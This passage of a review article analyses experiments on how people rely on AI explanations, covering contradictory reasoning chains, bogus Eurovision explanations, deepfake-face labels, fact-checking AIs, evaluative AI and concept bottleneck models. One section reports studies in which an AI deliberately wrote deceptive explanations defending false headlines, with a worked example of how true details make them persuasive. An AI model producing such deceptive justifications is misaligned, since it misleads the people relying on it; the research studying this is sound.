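| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
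| Wrong | Invented detail | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

People noticed contradictions and invented details much more often than omissions, probably because a missing step leaves no text to question. But omissions are the most common of the three errors in the explanations that Park and colleagues collected from six current models.

People were about equally good at telling contradictory reasoning from sound reasoning whether the verdict was right or wrong. They spotted contradictions 82 percent of the time when the verdict was wrong and 55 percent when it was right, but they also reported errors in 27 percent of the sound chains that led to wrong verdicts and 4 percent of those that led to right ones. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 55 points for wrong verdicts and 51 for right ones. People who disliked the verdict were mainly more willing to say that something was wrong. They may have been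 right, since reasoning that leads to a wrong moral judgment presumably contains a mistake somewhere.

### Contradictions cost more when the verdict was right

Agreement depended mostly on whether the verdict was right. When the reasoning was sound, agreement was 3.32 points lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. A contradiction lowered agreement with right verdicts by 1.24 points, but agreement with wrong verdicts by only 0.09.

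This is nearly the opposite of what one would want, and it seems to conflict with the result from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, where contradictions made people follow wrong answers less. The results probably differ because of what people knew beforehand. Few participants in that study knew how much water there is in a lung, so most followed Theta, and a contradiction could still make some of them stop. Most people have an opinion about whether an act is wrong, and they already disagreed with the AI's wrong moral verdicts, so their agreement had little room to fall.

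The contradictions also differed. Theta's contained true facts that supported the right answer. Park and colleagues made theirs by reversing a claim in reasoning they had checked for invented details. If the claim described something in the picture, the reversed version was false, whether or not the verdict was right. A participant who checked the reversed claim against the picture would have found a mistake in the explanation, but no new reason to change the verdict.

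The experiment can therefore show how much a contradiction reduces agreement with right verdicts when it works as a warning, but it is a poor test of whether people use true evidence against a verdict. Agreement with right verdicts may have fallen because people discounted the whole output or because they believed the false statement. It is unlikely to have fallen because people checked the statement and weighed it correctly.

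In this experiment, contradictions were equally common with right and wrong verdicts, so people could not use them to tell whether a verdict was wrong. The same was true of the mismatched pictures in the bird study.

### Noticing an error and changing one's mind

Among people shown faulty reasoning, agreement averaged 3.30 for those who reported an error and 4.08 for those who missed it. Park and colleagues conclude that when people miss an error, they rely on the output as if it were error-free. They add that this doesn't show that agreeing makes people less attentive.

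Much of the gap arose because people reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, and they disagreed with wrong verdicts anyway. If agreement had depended only on whether the verdict was right, the gap would still have been about 0.57 points, compared with the observed 0.78.

The same calculation for trust accounts for only about 0.39 of the 1.13-point difference in trust between people who reported an error and people who didn't. So noticing an error was associated much more with lower trust in the system than with a changed opinion of the verdict. People seem to have taken the error as a warning, trusting the system less because of its reasoning while largely keeping their own view of the case. But people who already distrusted AI may also have reported more errors, since the researchers could not control who noticed what.

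Confident wording may make readers less likely to notice faulty reasoning. Park and colleagues wrote three versions of each reasoning chain, using cautious words such as "might", neutral words such as "likely", or confident words such as "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4 percent of cautious chains, 47.0 percent of neutral chains and 40.5 percent of confident chains. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Similarly, confident wording had no detectable effect on reliance in the bird study.

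The paper describes these as averages over the three types of error, but they match the table above only if they include the chains without deliberate errors. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as real detections. The drop was largest for omissions, so some of it was probably in real detections.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could point out contradictions to people who would otherwise miss them. When Park and colleagues gave six models the same question as the participants, the models flagged between 70 and 94 percent of the contradictory chains. But an AI judge given a question of this kind also reported errors in 20 percent of the sound ones. An interface that highlights a clash between "213 million" and "two thirds" is more helpful than a label saying "this answer may be inconsistent", because it also shows the reader which figures to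 compare.

### Reasons that don't support the verdict

An explanation can be free of contradictions and still give no good reason for its conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) examined this with news headlines and an AI that deliberately misjudged them. An explanation counted as logically valid if, were it true, the AI's judgment would have to be true too. When the AI defended false headlines, people believed the headlines less if the explanation was invalid (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the heading and the coefficient indicate a decrease.

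The paper takes this as a sign that people reject bad arguments. But when the AI argued against a true headline, rejecting a bad argument would have meant believing the headline more. The estimate was again negative (−0.31), though compatible with no effect (p = 0.13). Invalid explanations may just have made people more doubtful of headlines in general, which would protect them from false headlines but mislead them about true ones.

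Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that had nothing to do with how the AI reached its verdict. In a two-stage design, they gave 80 people the lyrics and a 20-second clip of each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest songs and asked whether the song had come first or last. The "AI" was a program that gave the right answer for five of the ten songs and contradicted each person on about half the songs.

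Half the participants also saw explanations. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write a justification as if the prediction were based on that line. One explanation was that an Austrian song would win because a line about thinking it was too late suggested determination. It also included praise for the singer's delivery and the tempo, although participants had read that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

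Of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the verdict. The difference of 7.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, and Spillner and colleagues report no significant effect, so the result doesn't show that bogus explanations made people less likely to switch. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any AI output (70 percent right against 63), so it had less reason to switch.

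Average RAIR was 11 percent in both groups, and RSR was 93 percent with explanations and 91 percent without. People rarely changed their minds in either group. One sentence in the paper appears to reverse the group labels, because it lists nine people with explanations as giving up a right answer, but only seven people in that group changed their answers at all.

Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible, and nobody mentioned that some explanations referred to information the AI didn't have. One person noticed that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted each other. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations gave somewhat higher ratings but were, as a group, more pessimistic about the AI's chances of predicting the next winner.

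Every explanation in this experiment supported the AI's answer, so none offered a cue against it that people could use as evidence. The experiment could test only whether people treat weak reasons as a warning, and most participants apparently didn't. To doubt the explanation of the Austrian song, a participant had to remember what the AI had access to and notice that this didn't include the singer's delivery. Dividing 213 million by 430 million is easier, but most people who saw those figures, or one of the other two contradictions, still followed the wrong answer.

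## Experiments on fake images and false claims

Experiments with fake photographs and false news are closer to how people would use a detector than experiments with quiz questions or moral scenes. But few report people's responses separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so readers have to calculate some of the most useful figures from the published averages.

### How far a bare label moves people

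Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, measured how much a verdict influences people when it comes with no reasons. They analysed answers from 390 people in the United States, who judged 32 faces with the help of one detector and 32 with another. Half the faces were real and half were synthetic. Participants saw each face with the detector's label, "real" or "synthetic", and gave a single answer.

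The researchers assigned the labels themselves and mislabeled half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones, so the labels carried no information. They told participants that one fictitious detector mistook 3 percent of real images for synthetic and the other 30 percent. Half the participants had also read about two cases of harm caused by deepfakes.

| Read about harm? | Stated false-alarm rate | Followed "real" | Followed "synthetic" | Effect of the label |
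|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3% | 67% | 59% | 26 points |
| No | 30% | 74% | 53% | 27 points |
| Yes | 3% | 70% | 57% | 27 points |
| Yes | 30% | 72% | 63% | 35 points |

The last column is calculated as the difference between the other two. In the second row, participants judged as real 74 percent of the faces labelled "real" and 47 percent of those labelled "synthetic", a difference of 27 points. The labels shifted answers this much even though they carried no information and participants rated their trust in both detectors below the midpoint of the scale.

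Zhou and colleagues don't separate right labels from wrong ones, but their design sets a lower limit on how often people accepted the wrong ones. Half the faces labelled "real" were synthetic. If people followed 74 percent of these labels, they must have accepted at least 48 percent of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every right one. People who couldn't tell real faces from synthetic ones would have accepted 74 percent of the right labels and 74 percent of the wrong ones. The true rate for wrong labels is probably closer to 74 percent, since people are generally poor at this task.

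In the group that hadn't read about harm, people followed a verdict of "real" more often when the detector supposedly raised more false alarms. They seem to have thought about how reliable the verdict was, and may have assumed that a detector with more false alarms misses few fakes. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers hadn't told them the miss rate, which they also needed to judge the verdict's reliability. If both detectors missed 20 percent of fakes, 22 percent of the faces called "real" by the detector with more false alarms would be fake, compared with 17 percent for the other.

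### Adding a visual explanation

In *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), a representative sample of 381 UK residents judged faces with the help of an AI detector. Visual explanations raised their accuracy and their trust in the detector, but did not make them rely on it more appropriately. Participants often followed the detector when it was wrong and often rejected it when it was right.

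The abstract gives no rates for wrong verdicts. Higher accuracy doesn't show whether people used the explanations as evidence, because a detector that is usually right can raise accuracy just by persuading people more often. People may also have looked at the faces more carefully. If the explanations had shown people where to find a flaw the detector had misjudged, over-reliance should have fallen, but the abstract doesn't indicate that it did.

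### Claims with the evidence one click away

A false claim is easier to check than a face if the relevant sources are at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was and an explanation, and they could click to open the two passages the AI had used. The verdict was wrong for four of the claims.

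One group saw *verdict explanations*, which argued for the AI's answer by citing the passages. Another saw *uncertainty explanations*, which listed parts of the passages that made the AI more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence restating the AI's verdict and certainty.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had first asked pilot participants whether each claim was true or false, but they often read the passages and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to draw attention to the AI and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

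| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |

A sound decision here means using a correct verdict or declining to use a wrong one. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference. The largest gap in over-reliance was between the two kinds of explanation, at about 7 points with a margin of error of at least 8. Uncertainty explanations may therefore have a modest benefit, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

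Stated certainty had a clearer effect. People used 62.6 percent of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 percent of low-certainty ones. Stated certainty did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because half the verdicts at each level were wrong.

### Every wrong verdict came with evidence against it

Warren and colleagues print all their explanations, so readers can check whether the wrong verdicts came with usable cues. All four uncertainty explanations contained one, and so did all four verdict explanations, even though these were meant to support the AI's answer.

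| Claim and the AI's wrong verdict | In the uncertainty explanation | In the verdict explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics: "true", 73% certain | A passage says "not all tea bags" | "The vast majority of brands" use plastic |
| Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland: "false", 78% certain | A passage concludes that this is fair to say | The claim is "backed by evidence", but the figures are for council areas |
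| Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020: "true", 29% certain | Ronaldo was "among many other captains" with normal armbands | The same words, cited as support for "true" |
| The top issue for college students is the economy: "false", 49% certain | The economy came first in a poll | 37% named the economy and 33% abortion rights, but women put abortion rights first |

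For the last claim, one line in the appendix gives the AI's verdict as "true". This is probably a misprint, since the explanations all refer to the verdict "false".

These explanations are partly correct, a kind that detectors of fake portraits seem to produce only rarely. The Ronaldo example is especially clear because a reader who notices the words "many other captains" can reject the verdict without opening either passage, whatever the explanation concludes from those words.

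Both kinds of explanation contained evidence against a wrong verdict, which helps explain why they had similar effects. One presented that evidence as a reason for doubt, and the other presented it as part of an argument for the verdict. Even the control group could find the same evidence in the passages.

A cue against the verdict is more useful if it rarely appears when the verdict is right. Each uncertainty explanation made three points. For the four wrong verdicts, 11 of the 12 points lowered the AI's certainty, compared with 4 of 12 for the right verdicts. A reader who rejected the verdict only when all three points lowered the AI's certainty would have decided correctly on seven of the eight claims, or 88 percent. Participants did so about 70 percent of the time.

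That rule is easy to find in hindsight, and eight claims are far too few to show it would work elsewhere. Still, the cues seem to have been more informative than people's decisions suggest. Some people may also have chosen more research out of caution, even when they thought the AI was right.

Readers who opened the passages could also see when a doubt was baseless. The AI correctly answered "false" to a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, but its uncertainty explanation listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as a reason for doubt. In the passage, those words come from a sentence saying that a professor did *not* say this.

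### What people said about the mismatches

Participants noticed when an explanation didn't match the passages. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Another said that a verdict contradicting the evidence made the AI seem less trustworthy. Some people in the uncertainty group used the listed doubts to decide when to trust the system less, while one found some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused".

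Most of these comments describe a warning about the AI. They don't show whether people worked out that, for example, other captains had also worn normal armbands. Participants who chose more research were then asked whether this was because the AI was incorrect or because they needed more information. The first answer amounts to giving the opposite verdict, but Warren and colleagues don't report how many participants gave it.

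People also rated explanations as less useful when the verdict was wrong, apparently because they doubted the verdict. Ratings dropped by 0.6 points out of 7 for uncertainty explanations, 0.7 for verdict explanations and 0.9 for the control sentence. Because the control sentence contained no reasoning, these drops aren't good evidence that people had found flaws in the reasoning of the other explanations.

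Participants said they used the passages for 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64 percent of participants opened both passages for every claim. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues on contradictions, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Having the text on the same screen probably made checking easier, although the tasks also differed.

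Explanations partly replaced reading the passages. In the groups with explanations, 55 to 57 percent of people opened every passage, compared with 83 percent in the control group. Skipping passages did no detectable harm here, where the explanations quoted evidence on both sides. It would be riskier if an explanation quoted only one side, and Warren and colleagues warn about such selective quotation.

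They conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output regardless of which explanation they saw. That is plausible, but every group had the passages, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People's reports of what they used are also weaker evidence than a change in their answers.

People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which probably uses the same data. One set of trust figures from Warren and colleagues looks misplaced. In it, trust correlates positively with following the AI overall but negatively within each of the three groups, although the groups had nearly equal average trust. The negative figures would fit much better as correlations between trust and the use of passages.

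### Two wrong ratings among eight news items

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, is often read as showing that explanations make people blindly trust a wrong AI. It tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, who rated how truthful each of eight news items was, saw a simulated AI's rating and then rated the item again. One group saw only the AI's rating, a second also saw highlighted words and a readability score, and a third saw the rating and a short written explanation.

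The AI was wrong about two items, rating one true story as fake and one fake story as true. The researchers chose clear cases for these to make the errors easier to catch.

With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent. Journalists' accuracy rose from 88 to 89 percent, which could easily be chance. But on the two items the AI rated wrongly, both groups became less accurate after seeing its output. Crowdworkers still gained 9 points on average across all eight items, so they must have gained more than 12 points on the other six.

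To measure how far people followed the AI, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to its rating each person moved:

> AI preference = (final rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

The score is the share of the gap between a person's first rating and the AI's rating that the person closes after seeing the AI's rating. Someone who first rates a story at 80 out of 100, sees the AI's rating of 20 and ends at 50 scores 0.5. Scores were lower for wrong ratings than for right ones, and journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. "Blind" trust is therefore too strong a description, even for crowdworkers. But the comparison between items is rough, because a person who starts at 25 needs to move only 5 points to reach the AI's 20 and score 1.

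A bigger problem is that the analysis of wrong ratings combines all three versions of the AI. Schmitt and colleagues blame the written explanations in particular for blind trust, but they don't show that people who saw these explanations followed the wrong ratings more than people who saw none. The written explanations did raise crowdworkers' trust, so the conclusion is plausible but not established.

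The paper also doesn't describe what the explanations said about the two wrongly rated items. The researchers wanted the explanations to resemble the summaries on fact-checking websites. A genuine summary for the true story would have contradicted the AI's rating and given readers the evidence they needed, while one written to defend the wrong rating would have left that evidence out.

### Why the two fact-checking studies seem to disagree

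Warren and colleagues found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance, while Schmitt and colleagues say that theirs did. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Warren and colleagues compared people who saw each type of explanation with a control group when the verdict was wrong. Schmitt and colleagues, in the earlier study, showed that people moved towards wrong ratings, but not that the explanations caused this. People in Warren and colleagues' study still followed wrong verdicts more than a third of the time.

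The studies' designs could also explain a real difference. In the later study, participants could open the passages behind an explanation and check its quotations. In the earlier one, participants had the news item, its date and information about its source, but could not look up outside facts that a written explanation might rely on. Warren and colleagues also point out that their explanations quoted specific passages, whereas earlier studies used general summaries, which can sound convincing without exposing a mistake.

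The response options also mattered. Participants in the earlier study had to give a rating, while those in the later study could choose "Do more research", which is easy for anyone with a slight doubt because it doesn't require a competing answer. The later study also had twice the share of wrong verdicts, which may have made people warier even though nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

An experiment could test whether the passages made the difference by showing all participants the same claims and explanations but giving only half of them access to the passages. Schmitt and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Nguyen and colleagues in which wrong predictions lowered performance, but people did better when they could interact with the predictions.

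Access to the evidence may not be enough when people judge images. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues could see all the visual evidence, yet their judgments still shifted towards uninformative labels. The texture of a cheek is harder to interpret than a sentence about "many other captains", because the viewer has to know what a camera or an image generator does to skin.

### Reasons written to defend a wrong verdict

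An explanation might also contain no evidence against a wrong verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this case. Each of 589 people rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI's feedback and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only the AI's classification, and others also saw an explanation. The feedback was honest for some statements and deceptive for others.

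Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong classifications alone did. This comparison is the most useful one for judging over-reliance because the verdict is equally wrong with and without the explanation. Neither people's level of trust in AI nor their cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning a first intuition) reliably protected them.

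Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, though some of the difference may reflect how much room people had to change their ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline can change their rating a lot when an AI defends the headline, but only a little when an AI confirms the doubt. A fair comparison has to account for people's first ratings.

In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI defends the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The AI says that lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography produce greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions. A reader who looks them up will find that they are used in vaccine production, and may then believe the rest of the explanation. Checking this detail could therefore make over-reliance on the AI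 worse, because the detail doesn't help the reader tell whether the headline is true.

Danry and colleagues also found that logically invalid explanations were less credible. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports the same finding, but it appears to be an earlier version of this work, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The researchers made these explanations deceptive on purpose, but an unintentional mistake can look the same to the reader. When an image detector labels a fake image "real" and lists only details that support that label, its explanation is just as one-sided. The results may therefore apply to ordinary detectors more than the word "deceptive" suggests. They apply less well to explanations like those about tea bags and Ronaldo, which also contained evidence for the right answer.

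Explanations that contain no argument may do less harm, but they don't necessarily help. For a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) highlighted the words that had most influenced an AI's verdicts on short news items. When the AI was wrong, people's final answers matched its verdict about 61 percent of the time, whether they saw the verdict with highlights or the verdict alone.

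### Where recoveries could be counted

Three of these studies recorded people's first answers, which are needed to count recoveries.

| Study | Cue against a wrong verdict? | Answer before the AI's output? | Can recoveries be counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No, labels only | No | No |
| *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* | Not described in the abstract | Not described in the abstract | Unclear |
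| Warren and colleagues | Yes, in both kinds of explanation | No | No |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Not stated for the two wrong ratings | Yes | Yes, from the individual ratings |
| Danry and colleagues | No, the explanations defended the verdict | Yes | Yes, from the individual ratings |
| Yao | Unclear, highlighted words only | Yes | Yes, from the public data |

The study whose explanations clearly contained the right evidence didn't ask participants to judge the claims before seeing the AI's output. A new version could easily add this step. Participants would judge the claim about Ronaldo as true or false, see the AI's output without the passages, and judge the claim again. Some would get an explanation with the sentence about other captains, and others would get one of the same length without it.

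The data from Schmitt and colleagues could provide a rough first estimate. The 132 crowdworkers who saw written explanations each responded to two items that the AI had rated wrongly, for a total of 264 responses. If their first answers to those items were wrong 27 percent of the time, as crowdworkers' answers were overall, there would be about 70 cases in which someone could have corrected a wrong first answer. Comparing these with similar cases in the group that saw only the AI's rating would show whether the explanations made a difference. The researchers would also have to publish the text of the two explanations before any difference could be attributed to the evidence in them.

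## Experiments that show evidence apart from a verdict

In most of the experiments so far, people could follow a verdict without weighing the evidence beside it. Some designers have tried to make that harder by hiding the verdict, showing evidence for every possible answer, splitting the advice by source, or letting people correct the features behind the verdict. Each design could help people use a cue such as smooth cheeks when the verdict is wrong, but can also lead them away from a correct verdict.

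### Hiding the verdict

In the simplest design, a person looks at the portrait, reads the explanation without the verdict, and judges whether the portrait is real or fake. For the invented fake, the person would read about the smooth cheeks, the natural light and the pores, but would not see the word "real". With no verdict to copy, they have to decide whether the smooth cheeks suggest a fake.

But the verdict is also evidence, and readers lose that evidence when the verdict is hidden. In the less informative version of the earlier example, the detector called 60 fakes and 180 photographs "real" while remarking on suspicious texture. A reader who knows the verdict should put the chance of a fake at 25 percent and answer "real". The detector also labelled 800 fakes and 100 photographs "AI". Suppose it made the same remark about half of each group, or 400 fakes and 50 photographs. A reader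 who sees the remark but not the verdict then faces 460 fakes and 230 photographs, and should put the chance of a fake at 67 percent. If that reader always answers "fake", they will be right about 60 of the 240 portraits that the detector called "real", instead of 180.

In the more informative version, where the remark came with only 45 correct "real" verdicts, hiding the verdict does no such harm, because the reader should answer "fake" either way.

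Readers may still be able to infer the verdict when researchers remove it from an AI's actual explanation. In the portrait study, about 96 percent of "real" verdicts came with a reason that called the image natural, so most readers could guess the missing verdict.

### Evidence for every answer

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the system shows evidence for and against whichever answer a person is considering. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see the evidence for and against pneumonia, then do the same for influenza, and decide without seeing a recommendation. Miller worries that a recommendation makes people fix on one answer.

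For the portrait, suppose that smooth cheeks triple the odds of a fake, natural light halves them and visible pores cut them to a quarter. Starting from even odds, the three cues give odds of 3 to 8, or a 27 percent chance of a fake, so a detector that combines them would label the portrait real. A person who sees the three cues listed separately can look at the forehead, find no pores and discard that cue. The other two give odds of 3 to 2, or a 60 percent chance of a fake. But a real wedding photograph that has been retouched can also have smooth cheeks, natural light and no visible pores. If the detector wrongly reported visible pores there too, the same check would change the person's answer from right to wrong.

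Le, Miller and colleagues ran what they believe was the first controlled comparison of this design with two others. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction, with a chart of how strongly each feature counted for or against it. A second group saw the same chart but not the prediction. The third group also saw no prediction, but could look at a chart for each of the three prices in turn. Participants then divided 100 points among the prices according to how likely each seemed.

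The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Only the evidence, with the prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
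| Evidence for all three prices, no prediction | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Compared with the first group, people who saw evidence for all three prices agreed with wrong predictions much less often and with right ones somewhat less often. The larger difference in the last column suggests that they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Few of the designs discussed so far have led to that improvement. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

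Hiding the prediction without showing the other prices mainly made people agree less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing, and those with a hidden prediction often ignored the chart. The chart was hard to use without the prediction, because a bar showing that the fireplaces count in favour is of little use unless one knows which price they favour. Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which withholding the recommendation did help, and suggest that the explanations in that experiment were easier to connect to an answer. A remark about unusually smooth skin would also be easy to connect to an answer.

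The result for all three prices looks less favourable for an accurate AI. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, agreement fell by 20.6 points when the AI was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. If people responded in the same way to the detector in the portrait example, which is right 85 percent of the time, they would gain about 3 right answers per 100 portraits and lose between 5 and 6. The design would do more good than harm only if the detector were right less than about 76 percent of the time, or if missing a fake were much worse than rejecting a photograph. With three possible answers, that threshold is lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

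People's overall judgments also improved only slightly. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, where 0 is best, the group with evidence for every price averaged 0.267, and the other two groups averaged 0.290 and 0.295. By the published formula, someone who always gave their choice a 50 percent likelihood would have scored 0.25, better than any of the three groups.

This design also cannot help when all the evidence supports the wrong answer. For one house, every feature supported a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. The true price was high, but everyone who saw this evidence in the second experiment chose medium.

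### Why a second test found no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the design later that year and found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants read 20 characteristics of each of four people and used a slider to estimate the chance that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

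One group worked alone, and three others saw the AI's estimate, the evidence or both. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to click one button to see the evidence for an above-median income and another to see the evidence against it. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, and Kornowicz concludes that they thought about the task much as users of ordinary AI advice do.

Kornowicz points out that this task was more objective than judging house prices and paid more per estimate. But both differences should have given people more reason to study the evidence, so they don't explain why it helped less.

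The number of possible answers may matter more. With three prices, a person who saw evidence for all of them learned things that weren't in the evidence for the predicted price. With two answers, anything that favours an above-median income counts equally against a below-median one, so there is no second set of evidence to add. The AI also gets its estimate by adding the points for and against to its average estimate, so hiding the estimate hides little more than the total. The same would be true when people judge whether a portrait is real or fake.

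The buttons probably affected the results too. Le and colleagues' interface showed the evidence for a low price when it opened, which Kornowicz thinks may have influenced people's answers. Hiding all the evidence at first avoids that problem but makes the evidence easy to skip. Someone judging the portrait, for example, wouldn't read about the cheeks unless they clicked on the evidence for "fake".

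The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues found the clearest effects in how often people agreed with wrong and right predictions. The average score improved by only 0.023 compared with the recommendation group. Kornowicz mainly measured average scores, using four estimates per person instead of twelve, and could easily have missed a gain that small.

Seeing how the alternatives compare could be more useful when there are many. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an experiment on visual puzzles with eight possible answers each. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people who saw it with a language model's explanation chose the right answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw it with a probability for every answer.

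That difference is only suggestive. The comparison across all the AI-assisted groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems, which may have made different mistakes. In the experiment on law school admission questions, when the prediction was wrong, people with probabilities chose the right answer 35.0 percent of the time, and people with explanations from a language model did so 47.5 percent of the time. The AI in that experiment often assigned its wrong answer a very high probability, so the probabilities gave little sign that another answer might be right.

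### Separate advice from each source

Advice can also show what the AI concludes from each kind of information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. For each car, they saw photographs, the asking price, a list of specifications such as mileage, and the AI's overall advice. Half also saw two separate pieces of advice, one based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. The researchers got each piece of advice from a separate request to GPT-5.1, so the overall advice was not simply a vote between the other two.

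The overall advice was right for 75 percent of the cars, both when the photographs and specifications led to the same advice and when they didn't. The table compares people who saw only the overall advice with people who also saw the separate advice.

| Separate advice | Followed right advice (overall only → split) | Overrode wrong advice (overall only → split) |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
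| Photographs and specifications agree | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications disagree | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Splitting the advice made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, but only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 55 percent of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

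The change came almost entirely from cars for which the two pieces of advice agreed. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the overall advice was right. Agreement would often be weak confirmation elsewhere too, because the same model produces both pieces of advice and could make the same mistake in both.

The last row matters most for partly correct explanations. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever the sources disagreed, one of them was right. When the overall advice was wrong in these cases, the split display still showed the right answer from one source. People overrode the overall advice no more often than when they couldn't see that answer.

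This wasn't necessarily a mistake. The separate advice also included a dissenting answer when the overall advice was right, and the overall advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. So disagreement alone gave people no reason to switch, and they had to judge from the car itself which source was right.

Explanations didn't detectably change how often people rejected wrong advice, as noted in the first section, even though each one gave the reasons behind a single piece of advice and so could have helped. When the overall advice was wrong, people who saw only that advice overrode it 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.4 percent for people who saw separate advice and explanations for all of it.

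A portrait detector could likewise report "Skin: AI. Lighting: real. Overall: real." In the more informative version of the worked example, suppose that the skin result is "AI" whenever the explanation mentions suspicious texture. The skin result then differs from the overall verdict on 60 of the 200 missed fakes and on 45 of the 900 photographs that the detector got right. Someone who always follows the skin result catches the 60 fakes but rejects the 45 photographs. If people behave as they did with the cars, they will become less likely to question the other 140 missed fakes, where both results are "real", and will neither catch the 60 fakes nor reject the 45 photographs.

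The researchers suggest showing the separate advice only when the sources disagree, and telling people how reliable the overall advice is in such cases. That would avoid the false reassurance, but it would help people reject wrong advice only if the sources disagreed more often when the overall advice was wrong.

### Features that people can correct

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts which named features are present and then calculates its label from those features alone, so the list of features is a faithful explanation of the label. Users can correct a feature the model got wrong and see whether the label changes.

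Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Each photograph had six boxes below it, for features such as a striped chest or a white throat. A box was blue if the model had detected the feature and grey if it hadn't, and the model's label appeared underneath. In one version, people could click a box to change it, and the model recalculated the label. They then named the species themselves.

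Each of the 342 participants judged eight birds that the model had labelled correctly and two that it had labelled wrongly. The paper reports accuracy on wrong labels only for the group that could change the features. The other three figures in the last column are calculated from overall accuracy and could be off by about 5 points because of rounding.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the label was right | Accuracy when the label was wrong |
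|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | about 69% |
| The label | 85% | about 55% |
| The label and features | 90% | about 50% |
| The label and features they could change | 89% | 60% |

Seeing the features didn't clearly help people reject a wrong label. Being able to change them may have helped a little, but people with no AI appear to have done best on these birds. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people left in the no-AI group may also have been unusually attentive, because the researchers excluded many more people from that group for failing attention checks.

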